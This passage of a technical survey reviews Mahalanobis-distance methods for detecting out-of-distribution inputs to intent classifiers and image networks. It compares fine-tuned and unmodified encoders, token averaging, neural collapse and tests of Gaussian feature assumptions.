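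Later experiments support this only in part. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured the fine-tuned Mahalanobis score on two intent datasets and two news datasets, with unseen classes as OOD. The average FPR was 33.1% for BERT-base, 33.9% for RoBERTa-base and 34.6% for RoBERTa-large, so neither size nor pretraining data made much difference. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022), by an overlapping team, tested classifiers of sentiment, question type and news topic, with text from other tasks as OOD. Averaging its figures for the standard Mahalanobis score gives an AUROC of 95.8% for distilled RoBERTa, 96.7% for RoBERTa-base and 97.5% for BERT-base, so the distilled model did worst and BERT did best. For intents, size and pretraining data are therefore worth testing, but these results give no reliable rule.

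### Encoders without fine-tuning

A developer can also compute the Mahalanobis score from the features of a pretrained encoder that has not been fine-tuned on the task.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared unmodified and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with cross-entropy and with two other objectives. For most tests, the ID data were 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion posts on 20 topics. The OOD data came from seven other collections, including film reviews, image captions, news items and the OOD queries of CLINC150.

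With the threshold set to accept 95% of the newsgroup posts, the Mahalanobis score on the unmodified encoder's features wrongly accepted no OOD text from six of the seven collections and 1.2% from the seventh. After fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the same score accepted between 8.7% and 28.5%. For the CLINC150 queries, the rate rose from 0% to 18.9%.

Detection also got worse as fine-tuning went on. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data and RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, as OOD data, AUROC fell from 96.1% after one epoch to 94.5% after ten, while accuracy on newsgroup topics rose from 79.1% to 85.8%. The drop in AUROC was larger for a classifier of IMDB film reviews. With short review sentences from another collection, SST-2, as OOD data, its AUROC fell from 95.1% after one epoch to 89.3% after ten, while its accuracy stayed at about 94%.

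Uppaal and colleagues explain the decline by the shape of the feature space. In the unmodified encoder, all texts from one source form a single tight cluster, away from texts of other sources. One epoch of fine-tuning splits this cluster into widely spread clusters, one per class, and OOD texts then fall between them. On 20 Newsgroups, the average angle between class means rises from 1.5 to 91 degrees.

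An unmodified encoder cannot classify by itself, so a chatbot that uses one for detection needs a second, fine-tuned model to recognise intents. Uppaal and colleagues tried to avoid this by training only a classification layer on top of the frozen encoder. On 20 Newsgroups, this approach reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

The near-perfect figures are weak evidence about intents, because CLINC150 appears in these tests only as OOD text. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens (words and pieces of words) and CLINC150 queries average 9, so a detector that used only length would separate them almost as well. Seven of the eight tests with OOD text from another collection also use 20 Newsgroups as ID data. Chen, Yang and colleagues confirm the result for 20 Newsgroups, where the detector accepted 0.01% of OOD text with the unmodified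 encoder. But with the short sentences of SST-2 as ID data and text from other tasks as OOD, it accepted 35.8% with the unmodified encoder and 48.8% after fine-tuning.

In one test that resembles the chatbot's problem, Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news headlines and summaries by topic, using one group of topics as ID data and the other as OOD, so both had the same source and style. The unmodified encoder reached an AUROC of 55.0%, barely above chance, and accepted 93.9% of the OOD items. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised AUROC to 82.9% after one epoch and 88.7% after ten, and cut the share of accepted OOD items to 47.9%. These figures come from the paper's epoch-by-epoch results because its main table prints identical numbers for two different training objectives.

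### Changes of meaning and changes of source

These opposite results make sense once the OOD data are sorted by how they differ from the ID data. In a semantic shift, the OOD texts belong to classes that the classifier was not trained on, but otherwise resemble the ID texts. In a background or non-semantic shift, the classes are the same but the source or style of the texts differs. For example, IMDB and SST-2 both contain positive and negative film reviews, but IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences average 19. Many test pairs combine both shifts. Uppaal and colleagues classify pairs of newsgroups and other collections as semantic shift, while Chen, Yang and colleagues treat such pairs as a mixture.

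The next table gives the share of OOD texts that the Mahalanobis score accepted when it accepted 95% of the ID texts. All results use RoBERTa-base.

| ID data | OOD data | What changes | Fine-tuned | Unmodified | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | its own OOD queries | meaning | 12.3% | 73.3% | Chen, Yang and colleagues |
| ROSTD | its own OOD sentences | meaning | 1.1% | 31.3% | Chen, Yang and colleagues |
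| Some news topics | other news topics | meaning | 47.9% | 93.9% | Uppaal and colleagues |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 review sentences | source and length | 61.8% | 0.4% | Uppaal and colleagues |
| Tweets, toxic or not | Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | source and length | 88.5% | 44.4% | Chen, Yang and colleagues |
| 20 Newsgroups | OOD queries of CLINC150 | meaning, source and length | 18.9% | 0.0% | Uppaal and colleagues |

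Fine-tuning is clearly better for the two intent datasets. SNIPS with held-out intents also involves only a change in meaning, since all its queries come from one collection. ROSTD may be a mixed case. The unmodified encoder performs far better on ROSTD than on CLINC150, perhaps because ROSTD's OOD sentences have different authors and many are subjective or vague.

In the row for tweets and Wikipedia comments, the unmodified encoder missed 44% of the comments, and 74% of the tweets when the two datasets swapped roles. It does well when the sources look very different, but much less well otherwise.

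Chen, Yang and colleagues compared twelve existing methods on eight such pairs, four with a change of source and four with a change of meaning. No method did well on both kinds of change. The fine-tuned Mahalanobis score accepted an average of 33.9% of OOD texts after a change of meaning and 81.0% after a change of source. With the unmodified encoder, the averages were 70.7% and 29.9%. Nearest-neighbour scores showed the same pattern, and MSP did badly on both kinds of change, at 56.9% and 88.9%.

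Chen, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and saved it at several points during training. At each point they trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict two properties of a sentence from its feature vector: its length, and whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. As accuracy on sentiment rose, the probes got worse, and so did the detection of IMDB reviews. This fits the idea that fine-tuning discards information about length and word order, which sentiment classification hardly needs, but the evidence is a correlation. Three methods meant to preserve the original features repaired only part of the damage. The most effective trained the classification layer first and then the whole model. It cut the average FPR after a change of source from 81.0% to 60.3%, but raised it after a change of meaning from 33.9% to 41.6%.

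Their own proposal, GNOME, combines the two encoders. It takes these steps for each request:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis score on the fine-tuned encoder and again on the unmodified one.
2. From each score, subtract its average over held-out supported requests, and divide by its standard deviation over the same requests.
3. Average the two results.

Suppose a customer pastes a long legal notice into the chatbot. Its score from the fine-tuned encoder is half a standard deviation above the average for supported requests, low enough to be accepted, but its score from the unmodified encoder is five standard deviations above. GNOME averages the two to get 2.75, which is high enough to reject the notice.

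GNOME accepted 36.9% of OOD texts after a change of source and 36.1% after a change of meaning, so it does slightly worse than the better single score in each case but avoids failing badly in either. On intents, it did slightly worse than the fine-tuned score alone, accepting 14.9% of the OOD queries in CLINC150 against 12.3%, and 1.5% of those in ROSTD against 1.1%. It also requires running a second encoder on every request. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a chatbot that receives pasted documents, error logs or text in unexpected formats. If nearly all unsupported requests are ordinary short questions, the fine-tuned score alone is the better choice.

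### Which vector to measure

A detector usually computes the distance from the vector that the classifier uses, which is the first token's vector at the last layer, but it can also use vectors from other tokens and layers.

The usual choice of feature, the first token's vector, has two versions in RoBERTa, because the classification head passes it through a dense layer before the layer that produces the logits. Uppaal and colleagues measured distances on both sides of this dense layer. On 20 Newsgroups against RTE, AUROC was 94.5% and FPR 28.5% with the vector before the layer, and 92.7% and 37.3% with the vector after it. With the two groups of news topics, the choice made little difference. The derivation that links Gaussian classes to a softmax layer applies to the vector that feeds the logits, which here is the one after the dense layer, so it does not cover the vector that worked better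 on 20 Newsgroups against RTE.

Averaging over all tokens is the common alternative to using the first token, and its effect depends on the encoder. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' tests of an unmodified RoBERTa, averaging the last layer's tokens cut the FPR after a change of meaning from 70.7% to 56.4%, and averaging those of the first and last layers cut it to 47.5%. After a change of source, either average raised the FPR from about 30% to 36%. Averaging is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to use an unmodified encoder for intents, but the FPR remains above the 33.9% for the fine-tuned first token. Uppaal and colleagues saw no difference between the first token and the average, but they compared them only on newsgroups against other collections, where both were already nearly perfect.

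Chen, Bi and colleagues extended the work on fine-tuned encoders with Avg-Avg, which averages the token vectors within each layer and then across all layers. It defines the classes, means and covariance as before. The team tested it on the sentiment, question-type and news-topic classifiers, using text from other tasks as OOD. The figures are the average share of OOD texts that each version accepted.

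| Vector | FPR at 95% |
|---|---|
| First token, last layer | 17.4% |
| All tokens, last layer | 14.8% |
| First token, all layers | 13.3% |
| All tokens, all layers (Avg-Avg) | 3.1% |

Most of that gain comes from recognising foreign text. For a classifier trained on SST-2, Avg-Avg raised the AUROC against IMDB reviews from 69.9% to 97.6%, but on CLINC150 it raised the AUROC only from 97.6% to 97.9%. Probes suggest that the intermediate layers still hold information that fine-tuning removes from the last one. With a RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2, a probe recovered sentence length with 48.6% accuracy from the usual vector and 91.3% from the Avg-Avg vector. Length helps to distinguish long reviews from short sentences, but it helps little on CLINC150, where supported and unsupported requests have nearly the same average length. Avg-Avg improves the detection of foreign text with almost no extra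 computation and no second encoder.

Averaging can also hide what makes a text unusual. In a minimal example from *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), every sequence has two tokens. Normal sequences have one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups, even though their tokens are in different places.

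AP-OOD replaces the plain average over tokens with a weighted one. It keeps the Mahalanobis distance's sum over directions but learns the directions. For each direction, it gives more weight to the tokens that align with that direction, then compares the weighted average with the same quantity computed over the training data. Without the weighting, and with as many directions as features, the formula reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The encoder stays frozen.

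Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a model that summarises news articles, using texts from four other collections as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens accepted 39.7% of these texts on average, and AP-OOD accepted 4.7%. On a translation model the improvement was smaller, from 80.5% to 75.3%. These models have no classes, so the Mahalanobis baseline used a single Gaussian for all the data. They didn't test intent classifiers. Their example shows that averaging can fail with as few as two tokens, so it could also fail on short requests, but how often the tokens in real requests cancel out in this way is unknown.

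Another option is to start from an encoder that already produces good sentence vectors, such as Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT or RoBERTa trained on pairs of related sentences so that similar sentences get similar vectors. In tests by Chen, Bi and colleagues, unmodified Sentence-BERT accepted 11.5% of OOD texts on average, compared with 17.4% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. Fine-tuning raised Sentence-BERT's FPR to 13.4%. Adding Avg-Avg to the fine-tuned model lowered it to 3.0%, about the same as ordinary RoBERTa with Avg-Avg.

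Sentence encoders of this kind are still used for intent detection. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* uses a small one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, because methods built on the embeddings of large language models are hard to train and deploy. Its method learns boundaries around clusters of supported requests and rejects requests that fall outside them. The paper reports better results than its baselines on CLINC150, BANKING77 and a set of programming questions from StackOverflow.

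## Which directions of the feature space separate unsupported requests

The Mahalanobis score adds up one term per principal component, so researchers can leave out some terms and see how much worse detection gets. Such tests suggest that much of the score's success comes from directions that the classifier hardly uses. That would explain why the score can work even though its Gaussian model is wrong, since it would be enough for supported requests to vary little along many directions in which unsupported requests vary more.

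### Image classifiers and the directions they ignore

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the score detects OOD images so well when a shared covariance fits the features so badly. They hypothesized that the bad fit affects only the few directions that separate the classes, and that detection relies mostly on the other directions. They tested this on an image network with 512 features, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

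The first test was which principal components identify the class. A logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) reached 94.1% accuracy with all 512 components and the same accuracy with only the first nine. With the other 503, it reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

They then tried to detect photographs of house numbers with only some of the components. The partial Mahalanobis distance keeps the terms for a chosen set of components, S:

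MD_S(h) = sum over i in S of a_i²/λ_i

As before, a_i is the coordinate of h − μ_k along component i, and λ_i is the variance along it. Kamoi and Kobayashi also proposed the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the labels. It uses the mean μ of all training features and the covariance matrix Σ_all of the features around that single mean:

marginal MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ_all⁻¹ (h − μ)

| Score | Components used | AUROC |
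|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean distance to the mean | all 512 | 89.33% |

The 503 components with the smallest variances detect house numbers as well as all 512 do, and the label-free distance matches the original. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that the house numbers varied more than the CIFAR-10 images, even along components where the CIFAR-10 images hardly varied. The results in the table come from one network and one OOD dataset.

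The accuracy test and the class-conditional rows use different components. For classification, Kamoi and Kobayashi ran the principal component analysis without subtracting class means, so the first nine components are probably close to the directions along which the ten means differ. For the class-conditional distance, they first subtracted the nearest class mean, so the first nine components are the directions in which images of the same class differ most. The 20.5% accuracy should therefore be compared with the marginal distance on components 10 to 512. That distance's AUROC of 93.94% also supports the conclusion that directions almost useless for classification can be excellent for detection.

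The label-free distance does so well because it matches the class-based distance in most directions of the feature space. Measured from the overall mean, the means of *K* classes span at most *K* − 1 directions. Suppose we rescale the features so that the within-class covariance Σ becomes the identity matrix. Along any direction perpendicular to those *K* − 1, all classes have the same mean, so the differences between classes add nothing to the variance. Σ_all and Σ therefore agree there, and the two distances contain the same terms. This covers 503 of the 512 directions for CIFAR-10 and 619 of 768 for a base-size encoder trained on CLINC150, so the two scores can differ only in the remaining 9 and 149 directions.

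In the earlier example with two intents, the overall mean is (2, 0). Ignoring the labels raises the horizontal variance from 1 to 5 and leaves the vertical variance at 0.01. Request B, at (0, 0.5), gets 25 from the vertical direction under both distances, for a total of 25 with the labels and 25.8 without them. Request A, at (2, 0), has a marginal distance of 0 because it sits on the overall mean, although no training request lies there. The marginal distance therefore fails to detect requests that fall between the intents.

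If the Mahalanobis score uses information that the softmax layer ignores, adding a softmax-based score should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the marginal distance with ODIN, which is softmax-based. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet photographs as OOD data, ODIN reached an AUROC of 85.2%, the marginal distance 97.6% and the combination 98.9%. In a harder test, on a kind of OOD data not used to fit the detectors, the figures were 68.2%, 74.1% and 86.3%. Labels mattered more in that test. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the marginal distance reached 92.9% and the class-conditional detector, which uses labels, reached 96.5%.

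The small-variance directions can also mislead. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) report image tests in which the Mahalanobis score on a CIFAR-100 network reached an AUROC of 89.9% on house numbers, compared with 71.4% for MSP. On handwritten digits it fell to 43.4%, which is worse than chance, while MSP reached 99.4%. Euclidean distance to the nearest training examples has the opposite weakness, because high-variance directions dominate it. Peng and colleagues computed that distance separately in the leading and the remaining directions, put both on the same scale and combined them. This raised the average AUROC over seven OOD datasets from 91.5% to 93.7%. So the remaining directions are useful, but how much weight they should get depends on the OOD data. Ren and colleagues found that the leading directions matter most for OOD images that closely resemble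 the training data.

### The shape of fine-tuned intent features

Podolskiy and colleagues studied the same question for intents by comparing the features of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with those of a CNN trained on the same requests. The table gives averages and spreads. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles.

| Dataset | Encoder | Cosine between intent means | Length of intent means | Cosine between utterances and intent means |
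|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | RoBERTa | 0 ± 0.08 | 19.75 ± 0.23 | 0.96 ± 0.11 |
| CLINC150 | CNN | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 23.07 ± 1.38 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| ROSTD | RoBERTa | −0.05 ± 0.13 | 18.09 ± 0.36 | 0.95 ± 0.08 |
| ROSTD | CNN | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 19.12 ± 1.11 | 0.96 ± 0.44 |
| SNIPS, one split | RoBERTa | −0.16 ± 0.12 | 18.57 ± 0.64 | 0.98 ± 0.04 |
| SNIPS, one split | CNN | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 18.29 ± 1.08 | 0.99 ± 0.05 |

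(The spread of 0.44 must be a misprint. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so one that averages 0.96 can vary by 0.28 at most.)

RoBERTa's intent means are nearly perpendicular and almost equal in length. On CLINC150 their lengths vary by about 1%, compared with 6% for the CNN. The last column is similar for both encoders, because the CNN's utterances also point in nearly the same direction as their means. In this table, RoBERTa's advantage comes more from the distance between clusters than from their tightness.

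Right angles between class means are not very remarkable in 768 dimensions, because randomly chosen directions are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines that vary by only about 0.04 around zero. RoBERTa's 150 intent means are spread a little less evenly than random directions, perhaps because related intents stay closer together. The change during training is more striking, since Uppaal and colleagues found the class means almost parallel before fine-tuning.

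If every supported request lies close to one of 150 means, then all supported requests lie close to the subspace spanned by those means, which has at most 150 dimensions. Going by the cosines above, a CLINC150 request has on average about 7% of its squared length outside the direction of its mean. Fine-tuning on supported requests does not directly keep unsupported requests near this subspace. If unsupported requests lie farther from it, they should be distinguishable in the directions outside it, where supported requests vary little.

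Podolskiy and colleagues plotted the terms of the Mahalanobis distance for the CLINC150 test set as a heat map. Each row is an utterance, and each column is the term for one component, ordered from most to least variance. A vertical line marks the 150th component, because the dataset has 150 intents. For the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the unsupported requests stand out clearly to the right of the line, where the components have less variance. The contrast is much weaker or absent for the CNN and for RoBERTa without fine-tuning.

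According to the main text, unsupported requests score higher in the later components of this map, but according to the caption they score lower. Only the main text's version fits the detector's AUROC of 98.4%, since low values in 618 of the 768 terms would tend to make unsupported requests look normal. It is also unclear whether the map shows the class-conditional distance, as the caption indicates, or the marginal one, as the text indicates. A cut at component 150 has a natural meaning only for the marginal distance, whose leading components should roughly follow the differences between intents. The map is good evidence that the small-variance directions matter for intents too, but the evidence is only visual.

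The class-conditional and marginal Mahalanobis distances, and partial versions that skip the leading components, performed about equally well and far better than Euclidean distance. The marginal distance also held up better with less training data. So the labels are needed to fine-tune the encoder but add little to the distance afterwards.

This might also explain why Xu and colleagues found only a small gap between Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance with a recurrent encoder. If the recurrent encoder's small-variance directions carry as little information about unsupported requests as the CNN's, rescaling them would help little. None of these experiments tested this directly.

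### Neural collapse as an explanation

Tight clusters around equally long, well-separated means resemble a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found in image classifiers. Neural collapse sets in when training continues after the network already classifies almost every training example correctly. It has four parts:

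1. The features of each class shrink onto their class mean, so Σ approaches zero.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. The cosine between any two is −1/(*K* − 1). With three classes they form an equilateral triangle.
3. The weight vectors of the classification layer line up with the class means.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean in ordinary Euclidean distance.

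Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, for 300 or 350 epochs each, and saw this pattern throughout.

Collapse offers an explanation for how the Mahalanobis score separates unsupported requests. As classes shrink onto their means, supported inputs barely vary outside a subspace of *K* − 1 dimensions. The score divides by these small variances, so any input that departs even slightly from the subspace gets a large distance. This helps only if the shrinkage is uneven. If Σ shrank by the same factor in every direction and nothing else changed, all distances would grow by a common factor and the ranking of inputs would stay the same.

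The intent features fit the second part of the pattern loosely. Full collapse predicts cosines of −0.007 for the 150 intents of CLINC150, −0.09 for the 12 of ROSTD and −0.25 for SNIPS with five known intents. Podolskiy and colleagues measured 0, −0.05 and −0.16. The measured cosines are more negative with fewer intents, as predicted, but stay above the predicted values. The comparison is rough because the definition of collapse subtracts the overall mean before computing cosines, and their description doesn't mention this step. On CLINC150 the comparison is uninformative because the predicted cosine is practically the same as the average for random directions.

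The first part, the shrinking of each class, has weaker support on text. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured it while training BERT-base to detect toxic online comments and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. Neither task involves intents, but intent classifiers are also fine-tuned briefly. Uppaal and colleagues trained for ten epochs, compared with 300 or more in the image experiments.

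Even long training usually stops short of exact collapse. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, attribute this partly to the last layers, which cannot freely rearrange features that are far from collapsed when they reach those layers. The data can also prevent collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists equally large classes and consistent labels among the conditions for it. CLINC150 meets the first condition, with 100 training utterances per intent. BANKING77 can violate the second because some of its intents overlap, so nearly identical queries can carry different labels.

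Collapse of the training features is also weak evidence that the features of new inputs will collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on its training images but not on test images. A detector needs new supported requests to stay close to the means, but it estimates Σ from the training requests. If collapse on the training set were complete, Σ would be zero and the Mahalanobis distance would be undefined.

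Full collapse is therefore a poor explanation for intent classifiers, but a partial trend towards it is plausible. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) suggests that the clusters seen in practical models reflect such a trend, though this is an interpretation. The four parts of the definition describe only the training classes, so where OOD inputs land has to be measured separately.

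Two papers have made such measurements on images. *MahaVar* measured the share of each feature vector's squared length that lies in the subspace of the class means. The average share was higher for ID than for OOD images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) measured the part outside the leading subspace for classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. This part was larger on average for OOD images in 38 of 40 splits. For intents, the heat map is the closest equivalent to these measurements.

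### A score built on collapse

*MahaVar* turns the idea into a new score for image classifiers. An ID image should be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes should vary a lot. An OOD image that is about equally far from every mean has distances that vary little. The method computes the Mahalanobis distance to every class on normalised features, as Mahalanobis++ does, and then subtracts a multiple of the variance of those distances:

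OOD score = (smallest distance) − α × (variance of the distances over all classes)

Under full collapse, the squared Euclidean distance from an ID image is 0 to its own class mean and D² to every other mean, where D is the distance between any two means. The variance of these *K* squared distances is (*K* − 1)D⁴/*K*². If an OOD image is equally far from every mean, the variance is 0. The paper's proof allows some spread within classes, but it requires either that the OOD image point well away from every mean or that ID images vary only within the subspace of the means. The squared distances from an OOD image inside that subspace may vary as much as those from an ID image.

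The gains are modest but consistent:

| ID images | Mahalanobis++ | *MahaVar* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.80% | 91.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.75% | 83.80% |
| ImageNet, average of three networks | 87.75% | 88.64% |

On ImageNet, the variance alone reached an average AUROC of only 59.91% over several OOD datasets, so it is useful only as a correction to the distance. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour score did better than either method, with an average of 91.81%.

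The symmetric arrangement of means needs at least *K* − 1 dimensions, and the gain on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, depended on whether the network had them. The gain was 1.2 points for the two networks with more than 1,000 features and 0.3 points for the one with only 768. An encoder with 768 features has more than enough dimensions for 150 intents, so the method could work on intents, but the published tests cover only images. The developer also has to choose α, and *MahaVar* used OOD validation images to choose it. Developers of intent detectors usually have no OOD validation examples.

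### When collapse goes too far

Yang and colleagues found that collapse can also remove the signal that distinguishes OOD images. In six of their eight image datasets, training concentrated nearly all the feature variance in about as many directions as there were classes. The cross-entropy loss doesn't reward features that all the classes share, such as the look of a microscope image, so the network tends to suppress them for both ID and OOD images. An OOD image then departs only slightly from the subspace those directions span.

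Developers often add a small constant to every variance to keep the inversion stable, which can hide small departures that dividing by a tiny variance would otherwise expose. Suppose that ID images have a standard deviation of 0.001 along some direction and an OOD image lies 0.01 from the mean. The exact Mahalanobis term is (0.01/0.001)² = 100. If the developer adds 0.01 to the variance, the term falls to about 0.01, which is too small to flag the image.

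Yang and colleagues found a trade-off in images similar to the one Uppaal and colleagues found in text. Features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, missed only 1.09% of images from foreign domains but 81.21% of images from unseen classes in the same domain. When they fine-tuned such a model on a single domain, the features lost dimensions and detection generally got worse. Training the classifier to copy the part of DINOv2's features unrelated to the classes cut the Mahalanobis score's FPR on images from foreign domains by 11.6 points on average. A chatbot for one bank is also a single-domain classifier, so its encoder's features may lose dimensions in the same way, though these experiments used only images.

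Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tightened the clusters by adding CenterLoss, a training loss term that pulls each feature vector towards its class mean. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, this raised accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but lowered the average AUROC over three OOD datasets from 94.83% to 93.66%.

This is weak evidence that collapse does harm. The comparison used one random seed. Across five seeds, the version with CenterLoss averaged 93.37%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a best run of 94.48%, so a gap of 1.17 points could be partly due to chance. Ray did not repeat the version without CenterLoss. The final score also came from a small network that combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures and had been trained on some of the OOD types, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on the distance.

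Ray suggests two possible explanations. Tighter clusters may leave less room between classes for OOD images to stand out, and they may make the covariance matrix hard to invert accurately. The first is hard to reconcile with Ray's measurement that the gaps between classes grew from 2.5 to 7.5 times the spread within them. The second agrees with Yang and colleagues' analysis.

Podolskiy and colleagues similarly warn that an intent classifier's encoder could overfit and damage the geometry the distance relies on. In the closest test on text, which used held-out news topics, Uppaal and colleagues found no such damage within ten epochs.

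## Testing whether the features are Gaussian with one shared covariance

The Mahalanobis score is based on three assumptions: the features of requests for each intent follow a Gaussian distribution around that intent's mean, all intents have the same covariance matrix, and the means estimated from the training data are accurate. Any of these can fail without the others, and each failure affects the score differently and needs a different fix.

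| Assumption | Tests | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian shape | Spread of feature lengths; quantile plots; spread of distances within each intent | More supported requests have very high scores, so the threshold has to rise |
| Equal covariances | Average distance of each intent; variances of each intent beside the shared ones | The threshold is too loose for compact intents and too strict for spread-out ones |
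| Accurate means | Distance between the training mean and the mean of held-out requests | New requests score too high, especially for intents with few examples |

### The average distance of an intent

The own-class distance of training requests averages 768 over all intents, but a single intent can have a very different average. For intent *k* it is

average own-class distance = trace(Σ⁻¹Σ_k)

where Σ_k is the intent's own covariance matrix and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. This holds because aᵀΣ⁻¹a equals the trace of Σ⁻¹aaᵀ for any vector a, and (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ averages to Σ_k over the intent. The weighted average of all the Σ_k is Σ, which is why the overall average is 768 for features of any shape.

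Suppose half the intents have a covariance 0.5 times the shared matrix and the other half 1.5 times, perhaps because customers phrase some requests in a few ways and others in many. The average distances are then 384 and 1,152. If each intent is Gaussian, the threshold that accepts 95% of all supported requests is about 1,228. It rejects 10% of requests for the spread-out intents and almost none for the compact ones. An unsupported request near a compact intent can have a distance three times that intent's average and still be accepted.

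AUROC also falls. An unsupported request that scores 700 near a compact intent is farther out than any real request for that intent, yet it ranks as more normal than almost every supported request for a spread-out intent.

Non-Gaussian features can produce the same overall distribution of scores even when all intents share one covariance matrix. Suppose that within each intent, half the requests scatter with 0.5 times the shared covariance and half with 1.5 times. The average score is then 768 for every intent, and the threshold is again 1,228, compared with 834 for Gaussian features. At this higher threshold, a detector would accept an unsupported request with a score of 1,000, which it would reject at the Gaussian threshold.

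Comparing the scores by intent distinguishes the two cases. In the first, the average score differs between intents, and in the second, the averages agree but the scores within each intent vary too much. This check misses intents whose feature clouds are equally large but stretch in different directions, a pattern Kamoi and Kobayashi expect from a softmax classifier. Detecting this pattern requires comparing the intents' variances in each direction.

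### Feature lengths and quantile plots

Müller and Hein tested the shape on image classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One test uses the lengths of the feature vectors. The squared length in a class averages trace(Σ) + ‖μ‖² for any shape, but a Gaussian distribution also fixes its variance at

sum over i of (2λ_i² + 4m_i²λ_i)

where m_i is the coordinate of the class mean along principal component i. With 768 features of variance 1 and a mean of length 30, the squared length averages 1,668 with a standard deviation of 72. About 95% of the vectors would then have lengths between 39 and 43.

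Müller and Hein drew simulated vectors from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real feature vectors. For SwinV2-B, an image transformer, the real lengths varied far more than the simulated ones, both between classes and within them. A vision transformer trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of image alterations and regularisation, behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. They also tested the plain Mahalanobis score on the OOD photographs in NINCO, a hand-checked set. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the score accepted 58.2% of these photographs with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the augreg model. SwinV2-B had the higher classification accuracy, at 87.1% compared with 84.5%.

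Quantile plots test the shape more directly. Müller and Hein subtracted the class means, sorted the values along one direction and plotted them against the values expected from a Gaussian. Gaussian features would fall on a straight line. The features of SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3, deviated strongly from the line at both ends, which means extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian. The augreg model's features stayed close to the line.

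These plots pool all the classes, so unequal covariances alone could make them curve. In the example with covariances of 0.5 and 1.5, every intent is exactly Gaussian, but values beyond four standard deviations are about nine times as common in the pooled data as in a single Gaussian. The comparison of lengths has the same problem because the simulation uses the shared covariance. Both tests show that the combined model is wrong, but not which assumption failed. Plotting each class separately, with its own variance, would test only whether each class is Gaussian.

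### How length distorts the score

For SwinV2-B, the detector gave high OOD scores to images with long feature vectors and low scores to images with short ones, whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein then changed the lengths of the OOD vectors while keeping their directions. The detector caught every OOD image when the vectors were twice their original length, and accepted all of them as ID from half the original length down to zero.

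A vector of zeros can pass as ID because its score can be lower than an ordinary ID image's. An ordinary ID image deviates a little from its class mean in every direction, and in a model with 1,024 features these deviations add up to a score of about 1,024. The zero vector's score is the smallest value of μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k over the classes. If feature vectors vary a lot in length, Σ has large variances along the class means, which makes this value small. Developers can check their own encoders by scoring the zero vector.

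The effect matters for inputs that barely activate the network. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise or a single colour, and counted a detector as failing on a kind if it accepted at least 10% of those images. The plain score failed on 10 of the 17 kinds with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a model pretrained on image-caption pairs.

Short feature vectors are a less convincing explanation for poor results on natural photographs. Müller and Hein attribute SwinV2-B's poor results partly to the many OOD images with fairly short vectors, but when they compared models, they found that natural OOD images often have longer vectors than ID images.

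### Covariances that differ between classes

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the covariance matrices of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with one another. They used the features of a vision transformer, reduced to the 128 leading principal components to save computation. For each pair of classes they calculated

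d(Σ_1, Σ_2) = √(sum over i of (log r_i)²)

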